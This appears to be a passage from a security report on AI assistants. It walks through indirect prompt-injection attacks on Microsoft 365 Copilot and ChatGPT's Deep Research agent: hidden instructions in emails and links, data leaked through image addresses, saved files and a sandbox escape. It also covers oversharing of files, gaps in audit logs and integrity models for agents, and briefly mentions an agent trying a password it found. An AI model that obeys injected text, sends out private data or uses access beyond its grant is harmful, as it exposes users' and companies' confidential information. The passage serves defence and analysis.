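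*Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, an attack that exploited the same problem in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email with visually hidden instructions caused the agent to look for sensitive data in the inbox and visit the attacker's web address with that data attached. The attack worked every time in the researchers' repeated tests. Because the request came from OpenAI's servers, a company that monitored its employee's browser and computer might have found no trace of it.

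### SearchLeak and the link to a real Microsoft site

A year after EchoLeak, the data security company Varonis found another attack on Copilot, but this one required the user to click. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) explains the three flaws the attack combined.

Copilot's search page accepts a question in its web address, so a link can open the page with the search already filled in. Copilot treated the text in the address as instructions as well as search terms. An attacker could therefore use a link to tell Copilot to find an email and put its title in the address of an image. The employee who clicked the link didn't have to type anything.

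To block images in Copilot's answers, Microsoft wrapped the output so that the browser would show it as plain text. But it applied the wrapping only after Copilot had finished the answer, and the browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it. The browser had therefore already requested the image before the safeguard took effect.

The third flaw gave the attacker a way to send data out. Copilot's policy allowed images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing can search for pictures similar to one at a given address, and its servers fetch that picture to do so. The attacker gave Bing an address that pointed to the attacker's own server and contained the email's title.

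Even an email's subject line can give an attacker access, because many services put a login code there. The Next Web points out that these codes are often valid for several minutes, long enough for an attacker to use one. The attack could also reach calendars, meeting notes and any stored file the employee had permission to open.

An employee can still stop SearchLeak by not clicking the link, but the link lacks the warning sign that training teaches people to look for, because it really does lead to microsoft.com. Tools that check links let it through for the same reason. Taler advises users to inspect links to Microsoft services that have long, encoded endings, but this advice is hard to follow because many genuine Microsoft links look like that. Security staff have a better chance of catching the attack, because they can search their records for links to Copilot that contain formatting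 code.

In SearchLeak, the attacker's text was in a link that the attacker could send through Slack or WhatsApp, so it never had to be in the mailbox. Keeping strangers' emails out of Copilot's search would not have stopped this attack, just as no check on links would have stopped EchoLeak.

### ReLeak

On December 3, 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three more zero-click attacks on Copilot. Simonovich works at Cato AI Labs, which is Ravia's team, renamed after Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025.

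All three attacks begin like EchoLeak. The attacker emails instructions for Copilot to an employee, who doesn't open the message. Copilot later loads it into its context when the employee asks an ordinary work question. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports that Copilot refused direct orders but followed instructions that looked like legitimate requests. EchoLeak got past the classifier in 2025 in essentially the same way. The three attacks differ in how they get the data out.

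Copilot puts confidential information into the address of an image in its answer. When the browser loads the image, Bing passes the request to the attacker's server. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) compares this channel to the one in SearchLeak, which needed a click.

Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and save them to the company's storage. An attacker's email can make it create a file containing a link with confidential information in its address. Microsoft's servers follow the link when they process the new file in the background, which sends the information to the attacker. In Cato's tests, the data arrived between one and eight minutes after the chat ended, according to Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026). The employee did not have to open the file, and closing the chat immediately after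 noticing a strange answer would not have prevented the leak.

Copilot can write and run small programs, for example to calculate figures from a spreadsheet. It runs them in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate them from everything else. According to Microsoft's documentation, no network traffic can enter or leave this sandbox, but Cato's researchers got around the restriction and had a program send the data straight to their server.

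*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) states that Cato reported the flaws to Microsoft between July 29 and August 20. Microsoft fixed the code flaw on September 17, the file flaw on November 11 and the image flaw on November 15, all on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The image flaw therefore remained open for at least 87 days after Microsoft learned of it. The code flaw has a severity score of 8.6, raised from an initial 7.4. Scores for the other two were not yet public in early December.

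Rubrik Zero Labs, the research team of another data security company, describes a different hole in that sandbox. In an attack called ChatMate, a malicious document made Copilot run code and break out of the sandbox. The attacker could then keep sending Copilot instructions and reading its replies. This matters to anyone who relied on the documentation's description of network access when approving Copilot. Other agents that companies build with Microsoft's tools can use the same code interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that ReLeak works on them.

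Cato says it knows of no affected customers. This is weaker evidence than Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak, because Cato can't search Microsoft's records. In the file attack, the data goes from Microsoft's servers to the attacker's without passing through the employee's computer, so the victim would be unlikely to notice either.

Antipov also reports that the team found the attacks by directing AI agents to write test cases, study Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. An attacker with a Copilot subscription could use the same method without reporting the results to Microsoft.

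### What the patches closed

| Attack | How the attacker's text arrived | What the employee did | How the data left | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Asked Copilot a question | Image address, through Teams | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Link to a Microsoft site | Clicked the link | Image address, through Bing | By June 2026 |
| ReLeak (code) | Email | Asked Copilot a question | Program run by Copilot | September 17, 2026 |
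| ReLeak (file) | Email | Asked Copilot a question | Link in a saved file | November 11, 2026 |
| ReLeak (image) | Email | Asked Copilot a question | Image address, through Bing | November 15, 2026 |

After EchoLeak, Microsoft made Copilot remove footnote-style links and embedded images from incoming outside content, according to Reddy and Gujral. It also reportedly let customers keep Copilot from using outside messages in certain contexts. The first change addresses the notation that EchoLeak used. The second comes closer to the real problem, but Copilot evidently still read strangers' emails in the setup that Cato tested in 2026.

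Microsoft (2025), published in July between EchoLeak and ReLeak, divides the company's defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Spotlighting, the marking of outside text that Azure DevOps applied only in places, is probabilistic, as are the classifiers that look for injected instructions. Cato's emails got past Copilot's classifier. Ravia had complained that good examples for training such classifiers were scarce, and Microsoft has published more than 370,000 prompts from a contest in which over 800 people tried to beat its defences.

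Microsoft doesn't expect these measures to catch everything. It advises developers to assume that indirect prompt injection is inevitable and to design systems that contain it. For Copilot, this means limiting which files it can use, asking the user before certain actions, and blocking known ways of getting data out. Microsoft compares the approach to operating system protections that make memory bugs hard to exploit without removing them.

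Willison calls the combination of private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents data theft. An assistant without private data would be of little use at work, and so would a mailbox that couldn't receive outside messages. Removing the outbound channel is a reasonable strategy because it looks like the easiest of the three to give up.

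Microsoft has to find every channel. Its 2025 account says that when someone reports a flaw, the company also looks for variants and tries to protect against the whole class. Its record on images is poor by that standard. Ravia's post reproduced the list of addresses from which Copilot could load images, which included Bing and Teams. Both had a function that would fetch an outside address for anyone who asked. SearchLeak used Bing a year later, and ReLeak used it again after Microsoft had repaired SearchLeak. The list had more than two dozen entries, many of them covering whole families of websites, and the two Bing attacks may have used different functions. Still, Taler advises reviewing every approved site that fetches outside addresses. Those sites make up the class, and someone could have reviewed them in 2025.

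New features also add channels for leaking data faster than people can review them. Copilot's ability to save files and run code gave ReLeak two ways to send data out that EchoLeak did not use, though neither looks like a way to send a message. Microsoft sensibly requires an employee to approve any email Copilot drafts before it is sent. But Copilot loaded images, saved files and ran code without asking, and these actions can also transmit data.

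According to Pixel Magazine, the 2026 patches closed the three routes Cato had reported by which an email could send data out. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Copilot can now tell a stranger's request from its user's. Faisal quotes Cato's view that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security and benefits from that view, but three successful attacks that began with the same kind of email are good evidence for it. The assumption that an unopened message does nothing is still false for anyone who uses Copilot.

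Some attacks wouldn't need to send data out. A stranger's email could give Copilot false information, such as the wrong bank account for a supplier. An employee who asked Copilot where to send a payment would never see the warning banner, and blocking images wouldn't stop the attack.

Reddy and Gujral suggest that outside email should never share the context with the user's question and internal documents unless it is clearly marked, and that the model should treat it as having no authority. Marking alone has repeatedly proved too weak. Excluding outside email altogether would be effective against these attacks, but many customers would notice the lost functionality within a day. For example, an employee who asks Copilot to compare a supplier's new offer with last year's contract needs an answer that draws on both the outside email and the confidential contract.

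## Files protected by being hard to find

EchoLeak and ReLeak both began with an email from an outsider, but Copilot can also show a confidential file to the wrong person without an attack. An employee asks an ordinary question, and Copilot answers from a file that the employee had permission to open but would never have found.

Permissions on company file shares are often much wider than anyone intended. Someone sets up a site for a small project and leaves it open to all staff, or shares a folder through a link that works for the whole company. The contents stay private only because other staff don't know the site or folder exists. Whoever left the permissions wide assumed, perhaps without thinking about it, that files are safe if they are hard to find.

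### An innocent question about budgets

For an employee u to read a file f, two things have to be true:

may_open(u, f) and finds(u, f)

To read a file, an employee must have permission to open it and must also find it. Finding it depends on whether they know where to look, guess the right search words and think it worth the trouble. A search tool that respects permissions doesn't change which files the employee can open, but it finds almost all the ones relevant to the employee's question.

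Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search*, a help page for SharePoint administrators, gives an example from an invented company. Alex, a marketing specialist, asks Copilot for budgeting information. The company has a budgeting site that most people don't know about, so its owner never set proper permissions. Copilot finds the site and answers from it. Alex already had access to the site, so neither Alex nor Copilot bypassed any permissions. The owner had relied on the site being hard to find, which was sensible until the company started using a better search tool.

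Wide permissions have ordinary causes. *Secure and Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a set of Microsoft slides (Ke and Minasyan, 2026), lists the common ones in SharePoint. A site may be set to public, or its sharing links may work for everyone by default. Staff may give access to the built-in group "everyone except external users", which means the whole company. A folder normally inherits its permissions from the library that contains it, but someone can break that inheritance by giving the folder its own list, which may include more people than the library's. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* points out that people also change jobs and keep their old access "for a while".

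Earlier search tools caused the same problem. Willison (2024) recalls in *Top companies ground Microsoft Copilot over data governance concerns* that there were similar worries more than twenty years ago, when companies tried the Google Search Appliance on their internal documents. Microsoft's Delve, an app that suggested documents to staff, later showed an "uncanny ability" to bring up sensitive ones, according to *How SharePoint Online Restricted Content Discovery Works* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025). Copilot is better than either at bringing up sensitive documents because it searches by meaning, so employees don't have to guess a file's name.

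### Practical obscurity in US law

Long before companies had AI assistants, American judges considered whether the effort needed to find records helps protect them. In the late 1980s the FBI held "rap sheets", summaries of a person's arrests, charges and convictions, on more than 24 million people. A CBS reporter and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press had asked for the rap sheet of Charles Medico, whose family's company had alleged links to organised crime. They wanted only the information already on public record, and argued that Medico could have almost no privacy interest in events that courts and police had made public.

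The Supreme Court disagreed in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). It accepted that a diligent person might find the same facts in courthouse files, county archives and police stations around the country, but saw a "vast difference" between those scattered records and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". The Court also noted that nobody would have needed to ask the FBI for the summaries if they had been freely available. It adopted the government's term, "practical obscurity", for what the rap sheets would lose.

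The Court drew on an earlier case about disciplinary summaries that the Air Force Academy had posted on 40 squadron notice boards, usually without names. The judges in that case still recognised a privacy interest, partly because many cadets who had seen a summary might never have identified its subject, or might have forgotten.

The 1989 ruling's reasoning about compilation also applies to company files, although the ruling interprets one exemption in the Freedom of Information Act and doesn't oblige an employer to hide anything from its staff. Court records are also open on purpose, whereas a salary list open to the whole company is usually a mistake that the company can correct. The Court left the courthouse records open and withheld the summary, so it protected people by limiting the search instead of the permissions. Some of Microsoft's tools for Copilot work the same way.

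The effort of gathering information protected Medico, but that work has since become much easier. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) tested AI agents that gather personal facts about people from the web. Human experts found 15.4 facts on average, and the paper's own agent found more.

### What inspectors found without any AI

In November 2023, an employee at a US Department of Veterans Affairs medical centre called the department's fraud and misconduct hotline. The employee had noticed that searching for a colleague on the internal network brought up documents the colleague had recently worked on, including interview questions, reference checks and details of veterans awaiting surgery. *Improper Sharing of Sensitive Information on Cloud-Based Collaborative Applications* (2025), by the department's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), confirmed that staff with no business need could open such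 files. The problem was national, since any authorised employee could see them from anywhere.

The inspectors blamed weak controls. The department had set Microsoft Teams to private by default, but users could change the access to individual files. SharePoint administrators didn't always have full control over their sites, so they didn't know what was in them or who could read it, and nobody was assigned to check regularly.

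A second inspector general examined the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings. GSA OIG's *Sensitive Information Exposed in GSA’s Google Drive* (2025) lists files that every user of the agency's Google Drive, including contractors, could open. Among the files were courthouse blueprints showing the grand jury rooms and the server room, and an invoice with a vendor's full bank account number. According to Maxwell School's *Williams Talks to Washington Post About Improper Sharing of Sensitive Government Documents* (2025), more than 11,000 people could open the files, and the oversharing began in early 2021. In a later memorandum, GSA OIG describes another exposure and calls the incidents recurring. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports a similar finding at the Export-Import Bank, where restricted files were stored on a drive open to all users.

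The inspectors general's findings on oversharing are the most trustworthy because inspectors general have nothing to sell. But the findings are individual cases, discovered through complaints or audits, and none of them measures how common oversharing is.

### Where the percentages come from

Most published rates come from companies that sell software for finding and restricting overshared files. The most frequently repeated figure is that 16% of business-critical data is overshared. Petri attributes it to 2025 research on "the average Microsoft 365 tenant" (a tenant is one customer's Microsoft 365 system). Stone (2025), writing for the vendor Concentric AI in *2026 Microsoft Copilot Security Concerns Explained*, presents it as the company's latest finding, along with an average of 802,000 files at risk per organisation.

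Both numbers appear in Concentric AI's announcement of its 2022 report. They describe the company's customers in technology, finance and healthcare before Copilot was on sale, and they cover documents on companies' own servers as well as in the cloud. They also conflict with the announcement's figure of 500 million business-critical files for the average organisation, because 16% of that would be 80 million, about a hundred times the 802,000 reported. Five million would fit, so 500 million may be a misprint.

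Concentric AI's *Data Risk Report* for the second half of 2025 has newer data, from January to June 2025. Of the records that its customers shared with their whole organisation, 57% contained sensitive information. That figure covers only records shared that widely, not all files, and some of the sharing may be justified because staff need the records. The averages are also higher because the company left out values below 1,000, assuming that those customers had already dealt with the problem.

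Varonis's *State of Data Security Report* (2025) covers 1,000 organisations and finds that 90% had sensitive files exposed to all employees through Copilot. The average organisation had more than 25,000 sensitive folders open to everyone. A company with only a handful of exposed files could count towards the 90%, so that figure is a poor measure of how much of a typical company's data is exposed. The report's last page offers a free assessment using Varonis's product.

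*Nearly 1 in 3 Organizations Report AI-Driven Data Exposure Incidents* (2026) reports a survey of more than 850 IT and security leaders by ShareGate, which sells governance software. In it, 29% said AI tools had already brought up sensitive data when they shouldn't have. While 93% were confident that their controls could support AI responsibly, only 51% of organisations had reviewed those controls across the company since switching on Microsoft's AI tools. *Nearly two-thirds of companies have lost track of their data* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a survey by Thales, a security vendor, in which only 34% of organisations knew where all their data was.

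These sources all come from people with a reason to find a large problem, but the inspectors' cases support the same conclusion, and wide sharing is probably common in large organisations. It is still unknown how many files it affects in a typical one. A company can count its own with a report that Microsoft has offered administrators since August 2026. Microsoft's *New report on Everyone except external users* describes the report, which lists each item shared with "everyone" or "everyone except external users".

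### A permission fault or a lost control?

One position, stated in Petri's title, is that Copilot respects the permissions it finds, so the fault lies in the permissions, which IT departments should have fixed years ago. In support of this view, a curious employee or an intruder with a stolen password could always have gone looking for the payroll file. A company that blames Copilot may restrict it and leave the file open to both.

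In *Copilot didn't leak your data. It made it findable*, Sonnet argues that obscurity was an unwritten security control. Sonnet's example is an old redundancy list that an employee didn't read because they didn't know the site existed, a protection that depended on enterprise search being bad. The post makes the case well, though it is from a vendor's blog and has the byline "CTO AI Assistant", so a program may have written it.

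Both sides agree on the facts. Sonnet accepts that Copilot crosses no permission boundary, and Petri warns companies that depend on obscurity that Copilot removes "that safety net". They disagree about whether something counts as a security control if a determined person could get past it, which is true of most controls. A locked desk drawer won't stop a burglar, but it stops colleagues from reading what is inside, and a company that removed every drawer lock would expect someone to have approved it. If nobody opened the salary list last year and thirty people see its contents this year, the company is more exposed, even though the permissions are the same.

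Turning on such a search is therefore a security decision, and whoever makes it should be responsible for what the search exposes. Petri is still right about the lasting fix. Obscurity had already failed at the Department of Veterans Affairs, where an ordinary search was enough to find the files. Obscurity also kept the people who could have fixed the fault from noticing it, which may be why some files at the General Services Administration stayed open for four years.

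The practical disagreement is mostly about what to do first. Petri would keep Copilot away from known sensitive areas, such as personnel, finance and legal sites, then repair the permissions. Sonnet would delete old files first, because nobody then has to decide who may read them. The vendor behind the post sells scans that find old files, but the argument is sound for anything the company has no duty to keep. Concentric AI's customers averaged almost seven million records more than seven years old, about 12% of the total.

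### The audit log that left out the file

A company that can't always stop people from reading files they shouldn't can still hope to find out afterwards. Microsoft 365 keeps an audit log of who opened which file. Investigators use it when, for example, someone leaves to join a competitor, and they assume that reading a file leaves an entry in the log.

When an employee asks Copilot to summarise a file, the audit log normally shows that Copilot read it on the employee's behalf. On July 4, 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio found an exception, which Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes. If the employee also asked Copilot not to link to the file, the summary arrived as usual, but the log didn't show the file. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes the fault slightly differently, as a gap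 in the details of the audit event. In either case, an investigator couldn't tell which file Copilot had used.

Korman found the flaw by accident when he was trying to produce log entries to test a monitoring feature for Pistachio and noticed that some were missing. An employee who simply preferred answers without links could have caused the same gap. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had reported the problem a year earlier.

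Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told Korman that a full fix would be out on August 17. It didn't assign a CVE number, the public identifier for a security flaw, because customers didn't have to install anything, and it told him it had no plans to notify them. That reasoning works for most flaws that a vendor repairs on its own servers, but less well for a log, because the fix can't restore entries that Copilot never wrote. Customers still needed to know that they should stop treating their earlier logs as complete, especially hospitals and others with a legal duty to record access.

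Records of Copilot's activity can also go missing after Microsoft has logged them. Microsoft says customers who have enabled auditing need no extra steps to log Copilot. But companies usually copy the log into a separate monitoring system, and SANS's *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026) warns that Copilot's entries silently disappear if nobody has subscribed to the feed that carries them. Microsoft charges by use for audit logs of other companies' AI applications and keeps them for 180 days.

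### Alerts set to human reading speed

Security staff often look for data theft by counting. If a typical employee opens 30 files in an hour, an alert might go off at 200, since nobody reads that fast and the person is probably copying files. In symbols, the alert fires for user u when

N(u, t) > L

where N is the number of files u opened during the period t, and L is the limit.

Korman notes that when Copilot reads a file, the log records a "CopilotInteraction" instead of the usual "FileAccessed". He considers this correct, because the user didn't open the file directly. But a rule that counts only "FileAccessed" entries will miss everything employees read through Copilot.

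Other agents cause false alarms. An agent that logs in as the employee and opens files in the ordinary way might read 2,000 in an hour while preparing a report. This sets off the alert, and staff find an innocent explanation. After a week of false alarms, somebody raises the limit to 5,000 files an hour. A departing employee can then copy 4,000 files an hour without setting off the alert.

Concentric AI reports that over six months, Copilot accessed almost three million sensitive records per organisation in a little over 3,000 user interactions, or about 1,000 records per interaction. The report doesn't define "accessed", and the number may include records that the search considered but didn't use, since a model would rarely need a thousand documents for one answer. Even so, no limit based on how much a person reads would suit Copilot.

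Access volume may be the wrong measure for alerts, because one question about pay can reveal a whole salary list and leave a single log entry. A company needs to check which log entries its alerts count and whether it can distinguish an agent's file access from its user's. For the most sensitive files, an alert on any access by someone outside the responsible team would catch more than a limit on volume.

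### Passwords in old tickets and chats

An engineer pastes a database password into a ticket so that a colleague can finish a job overnight. The colleague finishes, someone closes the ticket, and nobody changes the password. This was a bad habit, but a person would have had to know the password was there to find it among thousands of closed tickets. Sonnet says mail is the worst place for such leftovers and lists working credentials among the things its reviews find, but gives no counts.

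An agent can find that line when an employee asks how to connect to the billing database, since the ticket closely matches the question. If the agent can also run commands, it may try the password without anyone intending harm, because logging in is the obvious next step. The search respected the permissions on the ticket, but the password in it could let the employee into a database they may have no right to use.

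Deleting a message that contains a password doesn't reveal who has already read it, so the company also has to change the password. Scanning software can find keys that have a fixed format, but it will often miss a sentence such as "same as the old server but with 2019 at the end", which a language model would easily understand. An attacker who hijacks an agent can use it to search for such hints.

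### Microsoft's tools for hiding files from Copilot

Microsoft offers several ways to limit what Copilot can find:

| Tool | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted SharePoint Search | Limits company-wide search and Copilot to an approved list of up to 100 sites | Users' own files, files they used recently and files that colleagues shared with them directly |
| Restricted Content Discovery | Hides chosen sites from company-wide search and Copilot | Anyone with permission can still open the files, and Copilot can summarise a file that is already open |
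| Restricted access control | Lets only chosen groups open a site, even if someone has shared individual files more widely | Everything on the site, to anyone in those groups |
| Data loss prevention policies | Stop Copilot from processing files with certain labels | Files that nobody has labelled |

Restricted SharePoint Search is a crude stopgap that also limits ordinary searches by employees who don't use Copilot. A hub site, which links related sites, counts as one entry on the list of approved sites, but approving it also includes all its associated sites, so an administrator has to check the permissions on each one.

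Restricted Content Discovery is more selective, but Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* lists its limits. The setting can't be applied to OneDrive, where employees keep their own files and may have shared a folder years ago. On a site with more than 500,000 items, the change can take over a week to reach search and Copilot. Microsoft also warns against overusing the setting, because Copilot's answers get worse as it loses material.

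Until this summer, the tool also had an exception for files that a user had recently viewed, edited or shared. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that it would remove the exception. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026), the change should have little practical effect, since the affected users had already found the files.

Of the four, only restricted access control changes who can open a file, so it also stops a person who knows the address. Data loss prevention depends on labels, and Varonis found that just one in ten companies had labelled files. Writing "confidential" in the document is a poor substitute. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) tested this by adding notices that restricted information to a particular role, and only three agents improved by 3% or more. The notices prompted most of the agents to engage with the text.

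Employees may also connect other companies' assistants to the same files. Microsoft's *Security risks for customers using other AI tools* describes a test on May 18, 2026, in which Microsoft gave the same prompt to Copilot and the business versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and varied the protection on the file. None could open a file that the user had no permission to read. When a policy barred Copilot from processing a labelled file, Copilot refused it and the other three read it. Restricted access control kept the contents from all four, though Claude reported that the file existed and gave a brief summary based on search metadata.

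Microsoft was comparing rivals with its own product, using a policy written for Copilot, so the result is less damning than it looks. Connectors that copy files into another vendor's index pose a more awkward problem. ChatGPT and Gemini both offer these, and they apply the permissions that SharePoint had at the last synchronisation. If a company restricts its budgeting site to the finance team, an assistant using the copied files may keep answering other employees' questions from them until the next synchronisation.

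## Threat-modelling methods for finding reader assumptions

Security researchers found most of the attacks described so far by testing finished products. In threat modelling, a team instead describes how a system is supposed to work, lists what an attacker could do to each part, and decides what to change. Companies often do this before launching a product, so a good threat model could reveal a reader assumption before anyone connects an agent to the store.

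### Data-flow diagrams and STRIDE

The team usually starts with a data-flow diagram, which shows external entities (people and outside systems), processes (running programs) and data stores, with arrows for the data that moves between them. The team then draws trust boundaries, which are lines separating parties or components that the team trusts to different degrees. A company's public ticket form sits on a trust boundary because it passes text from strangers to the company's software. Reviewers pay most attention to the arrows that cross a boundary.

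To decide what could go wrong at each point, many teams use STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft named after the initials of six kinds of threat. In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (2025), Huang recommends it as a starting point because it is fairly easy to learn. Applied to a support queue, it covers threats such as these:

| Category | Meaning | Example in a support queue |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A stranger submits a ticket in a customer's name |
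| Tampering | Changing data without permission | A customer edits another customer's ticket |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | An employee denies having issued a refund |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong person | A customer reads another customer's ticket |
| Denial of service | Making a system unusable | A script submits a million tickets |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one shouldn't have | A customer obtains a staff member's access |

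### The missing arrow

Suppose a company drew up a threat model for its firewall before it used any agents. The part that later matters for Ghostjacking might look like this, with a vertical bar for the trust boundary:

visitor → | → firewall → log → analyst

The visitor's request is the only arrow that crosses the boundary, so the reviewer starts there and finds that the firewall blocks hostile requests. At the log, the reviewer checks whether a visitor could read it, alter old entries or fill the disk. Visitors can add text, but the log exists to record what they send, so this doesn't count as tampering. The analyst is a person, so the reviewer considers whether someone could impersonate the analyst and whether the analyst could deny having done something. The reviewer answers all these questions correctly and finds no problem.

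Ghostjacking is elevation of privilege, since a visitor ends up changing the company's DNS records. But in a common form of STRIDE, reviewers consider that category only for processes, and the only process in this diagram is the firewall, which works correctly. The diagram also has no arrow from the log to the DNS records. The analyst can change those records, but a data-flow diagram rarely shows a person reading something and deciding to act on it.

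An agent turns that decision into a flow of data between programs:

visitor → | → firewall → log → agent → DNS records

A reviewer who saw this diagram would have a good chance of finding the problem. But the team that adds the agent may well draw only its own project, which starts at the log. Everything in that diagram is inside the company, so no arrow crosses a trust boundary. The firewall team's diagram ends at the analyst. Both diagrams are accurate, but neither shows the whole attack, which starts in the firewall team's diagram and ends in the agent team's.

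STRIDE's six categories still describe attacks on agents well, although Bishop Fox's *Taking MAESTRO in STRIDE*, a post on the security firm's blog, says STRIDE "breaks down" for agents. Agents are awkward to draw because an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor all at once, and one program may trust it as an insider while another should treat it as a possible attacker. But a reviewer who drew the agent as a process, with arrows to everything it can change, would reach the right category. Adding categories for AI wouldn't help a reviewer whose diagram leaves out the agent.

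### Biba's rules

The log in these diagrams is inside the company, but some of its text came from outside. A trust boundary drawn around machines can't show this. Kenneth Biba's 1977 integrity model gives a trust level to the data itself, so it can represent outside text in an internal log.

Biba was working on a secure version of Multics, a multi-user operating system, for the US military. Earlier models had mostly dealt with secrecy. Biba's example of what they missed was a database of transport routes that many unimportant programs might need to read, but that military logistics would depend on in an emergency. Almost nobody should be able to change the database, even though almost anyone could be allowed to see it, so a single secrecy level could not describe the protection it needed.

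Biba also distinguished direct sabotage, in which an attacker alters the data, from indirect sabotage, in which a trusted program uses something the attacker prepared. He compared the first to stabbing a person and the second to poisoning their food. Indirect prompt injection is a form of indirect sabotage.

The model calls a running program a subject, s, and a piece of stored data an object, o. Each has an integrity level, written i(s) or i(o), and a higher number means more trust. Under the strict version:

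s may read o only if i(s) ≤ i(o)

s may write to o only if i(o) ≤ i(s)

A trusted program therefore can't read less trusted data, and an untrusted program can't change more trusted data. The low-water mark version keeps the rule for writing but lets a program read anything, at a price:

after s reads o, i(s) becomes min(i(s), i(o))

The program's level falls to that of the least trusted thing it has read, and it stays there.

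#### An agent reads one ticket

For example, an agent might read support tickets and issue refunds. Anyone can write a ticket, so tickets have level 1. Only staff may change the refund records, which have level 2. The agent also starts at level 2 because it works for a member of staff.

Under the strict rule, the agent can't open the ticket, because 2 is greater than 1. The company could run the agent at level 1 instead. It could then read the ticket, but it couldn't issue the refund. To do both, it would need a level that satisfies

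i(refund records) ≤ i(agent) ≤ i(ticket)

With the numbers filled in, this becomes 2 ≤ i(agent) ≤ 1, which is impossible. The same problem arises for any agent that reads outsiders' text and changes something outsiders shouldn't control. The strict rule would therefore exclude most of the agents companies want, including those that fix reported bugs or correct a setting after reading a log. An agent at level 1 could still read tickets, draft replies and look up orders, because the rule lets a program read data more trusted than itself.

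Under the low-water mark rule, the agent may open the ticket, but its level then falls to min(2, 1) = 1, so it can draft a reply but can no longer issue refunds. This happens with every ticket, whether or not it contains an attack. Because the rule doesn't depend on detecting attacks, disguising one doesn't help the attacker, but a customer who is owed money has to wait for a person to issue the refund.

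Biba saw that a program could lock itself out of its own work in this way and that only a restart would restore its level. For an agent, a restart means a new context without the ticket. Writing a summary of the ticket for its successor doesn't help, because the summary can have at most level 1 and the successor drops to level 1 when it reads it.

This holds for longer chains too. Suppose one program reads o₁ and writes o₂, and another reads o₂ and writes o₃. The strict rules require

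i(o₃) ≤ i(s₂) ≤ i(o₂) ≤ i(s₁) ≤ i(o₁)

so the last object can't have a higher level than the first. Biba proved the same result for the low-water mark. In the Ghostjacking attack that used Sentry's agent Seer, either version would have given Seer's analysis the level of the fake error report, however much the coding agent trusted Seer.

#### Staff and the ring policy

Biba described a third version, the ring policy, in which levels never change. Programs may read anything but may write only to things at or below their own level. The idea, according to Purdue University course slides, is that "subjects are trusted to process inputs correctly".

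Companies have always applied the ring policy to their staff. An analyst may read attackers' messages in the morning and change a firewall setting in the afternoon, because the company trusts the analyst not to obey the messages. When the company gives an agent the analyst's account, it extends the same trust to the agent, usually without discussing whether the agent deserves it. Most of the reader assumptions in the earlier sections apply the ring policy to a reader that nobody had assessed.

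#### Setting the levels

All these guarantees depend on someone assigning the right levels. If an administrator gives the firewall's log a high level because it is on the company's own server, even the strict rule lets a privileged agent read it and change the DNS records. A store's level has to reflect the least trusted person who can put text into it, wherever the store is kept.

Assigning a single level to a whole log is also crude, because the time of a request should have a higher level than the user agent. An agent that counts requests by hour could keep its privileges if the logging software gave it only the times.

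One of Biba's variants blocks nothing and only records trust levels, which makes it useful for an audit. When a program reads something less trusted, its recorded level falls, and when it then writes to a store, the store's recorded level falls too. In Mikhalev's experiment with Cypress, the internal test failure message that contained a customer's note would have been recorded at level 1. Security engineers now call this kind of mark taint. It applies to data that an untrusted party could have written and to anything derived from that data.

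The weakness is that levels only fall. Customers' words spread through reports, summaries and chats, so after a year most of a company's data stores might be at level 1. The record then shows where outsiders' text could have gone, but gives little help in deciding which data store to deal with first.

#### What Biba's rules let through

Biba's rules protect data from improper changes but don't keep it secret. In the Supabase demonstration, the low-water mark rule would have lowered the assistant to level 1 when it read the stranger's ticket. The rule doesn't limit reading, so the assistant could still have read the token table. It could then have copied the tokens into the ticket without breaking any rule, because the ticket is also at level 1.

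A newer rule covers this case. David C takes it from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. If an agent reads emails from strangers, it should have no tools that the company would refuse to give a stranger. The rule is close to the low-water mark, but privileges include the right to read. Where several people wrote the text, the rule can be written as

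P(agent) = P(user) ∩ P(author 1) ∩ … ∩ P(author n)

P is the set of actions a person may take, and ∩ means only the actions that everyone involved may take. Under this rule, the Supabase assistant would have had the customer's privileges after reading the ticket, so it couldn't have opened the token table. It could still have looked up that customer's own orders, which is much of what a support agent needs.

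Lowering the assistant's privileges when it read the ticket would not have been enough if it had already read the tokens, because they would still have been in its context. A stranger is allowed to send web requests, so an agent with a stranger's privileges could still send the tokens out in an image URL. The rule has to cover what is already in the context as well as what the agent does next.

It can also block legitimate requests. An employee who wanted Copilot to compare a supplier's offer with last year's contract might get no answer, because the supplier has no right to open the company's files.

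### Current guidance

Since late 2025, government agencies and industry groups have published a good deal of advice on agents. The Australian Signals Directorate led the writing of *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), with co-authors from cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved, announced it on May 1.

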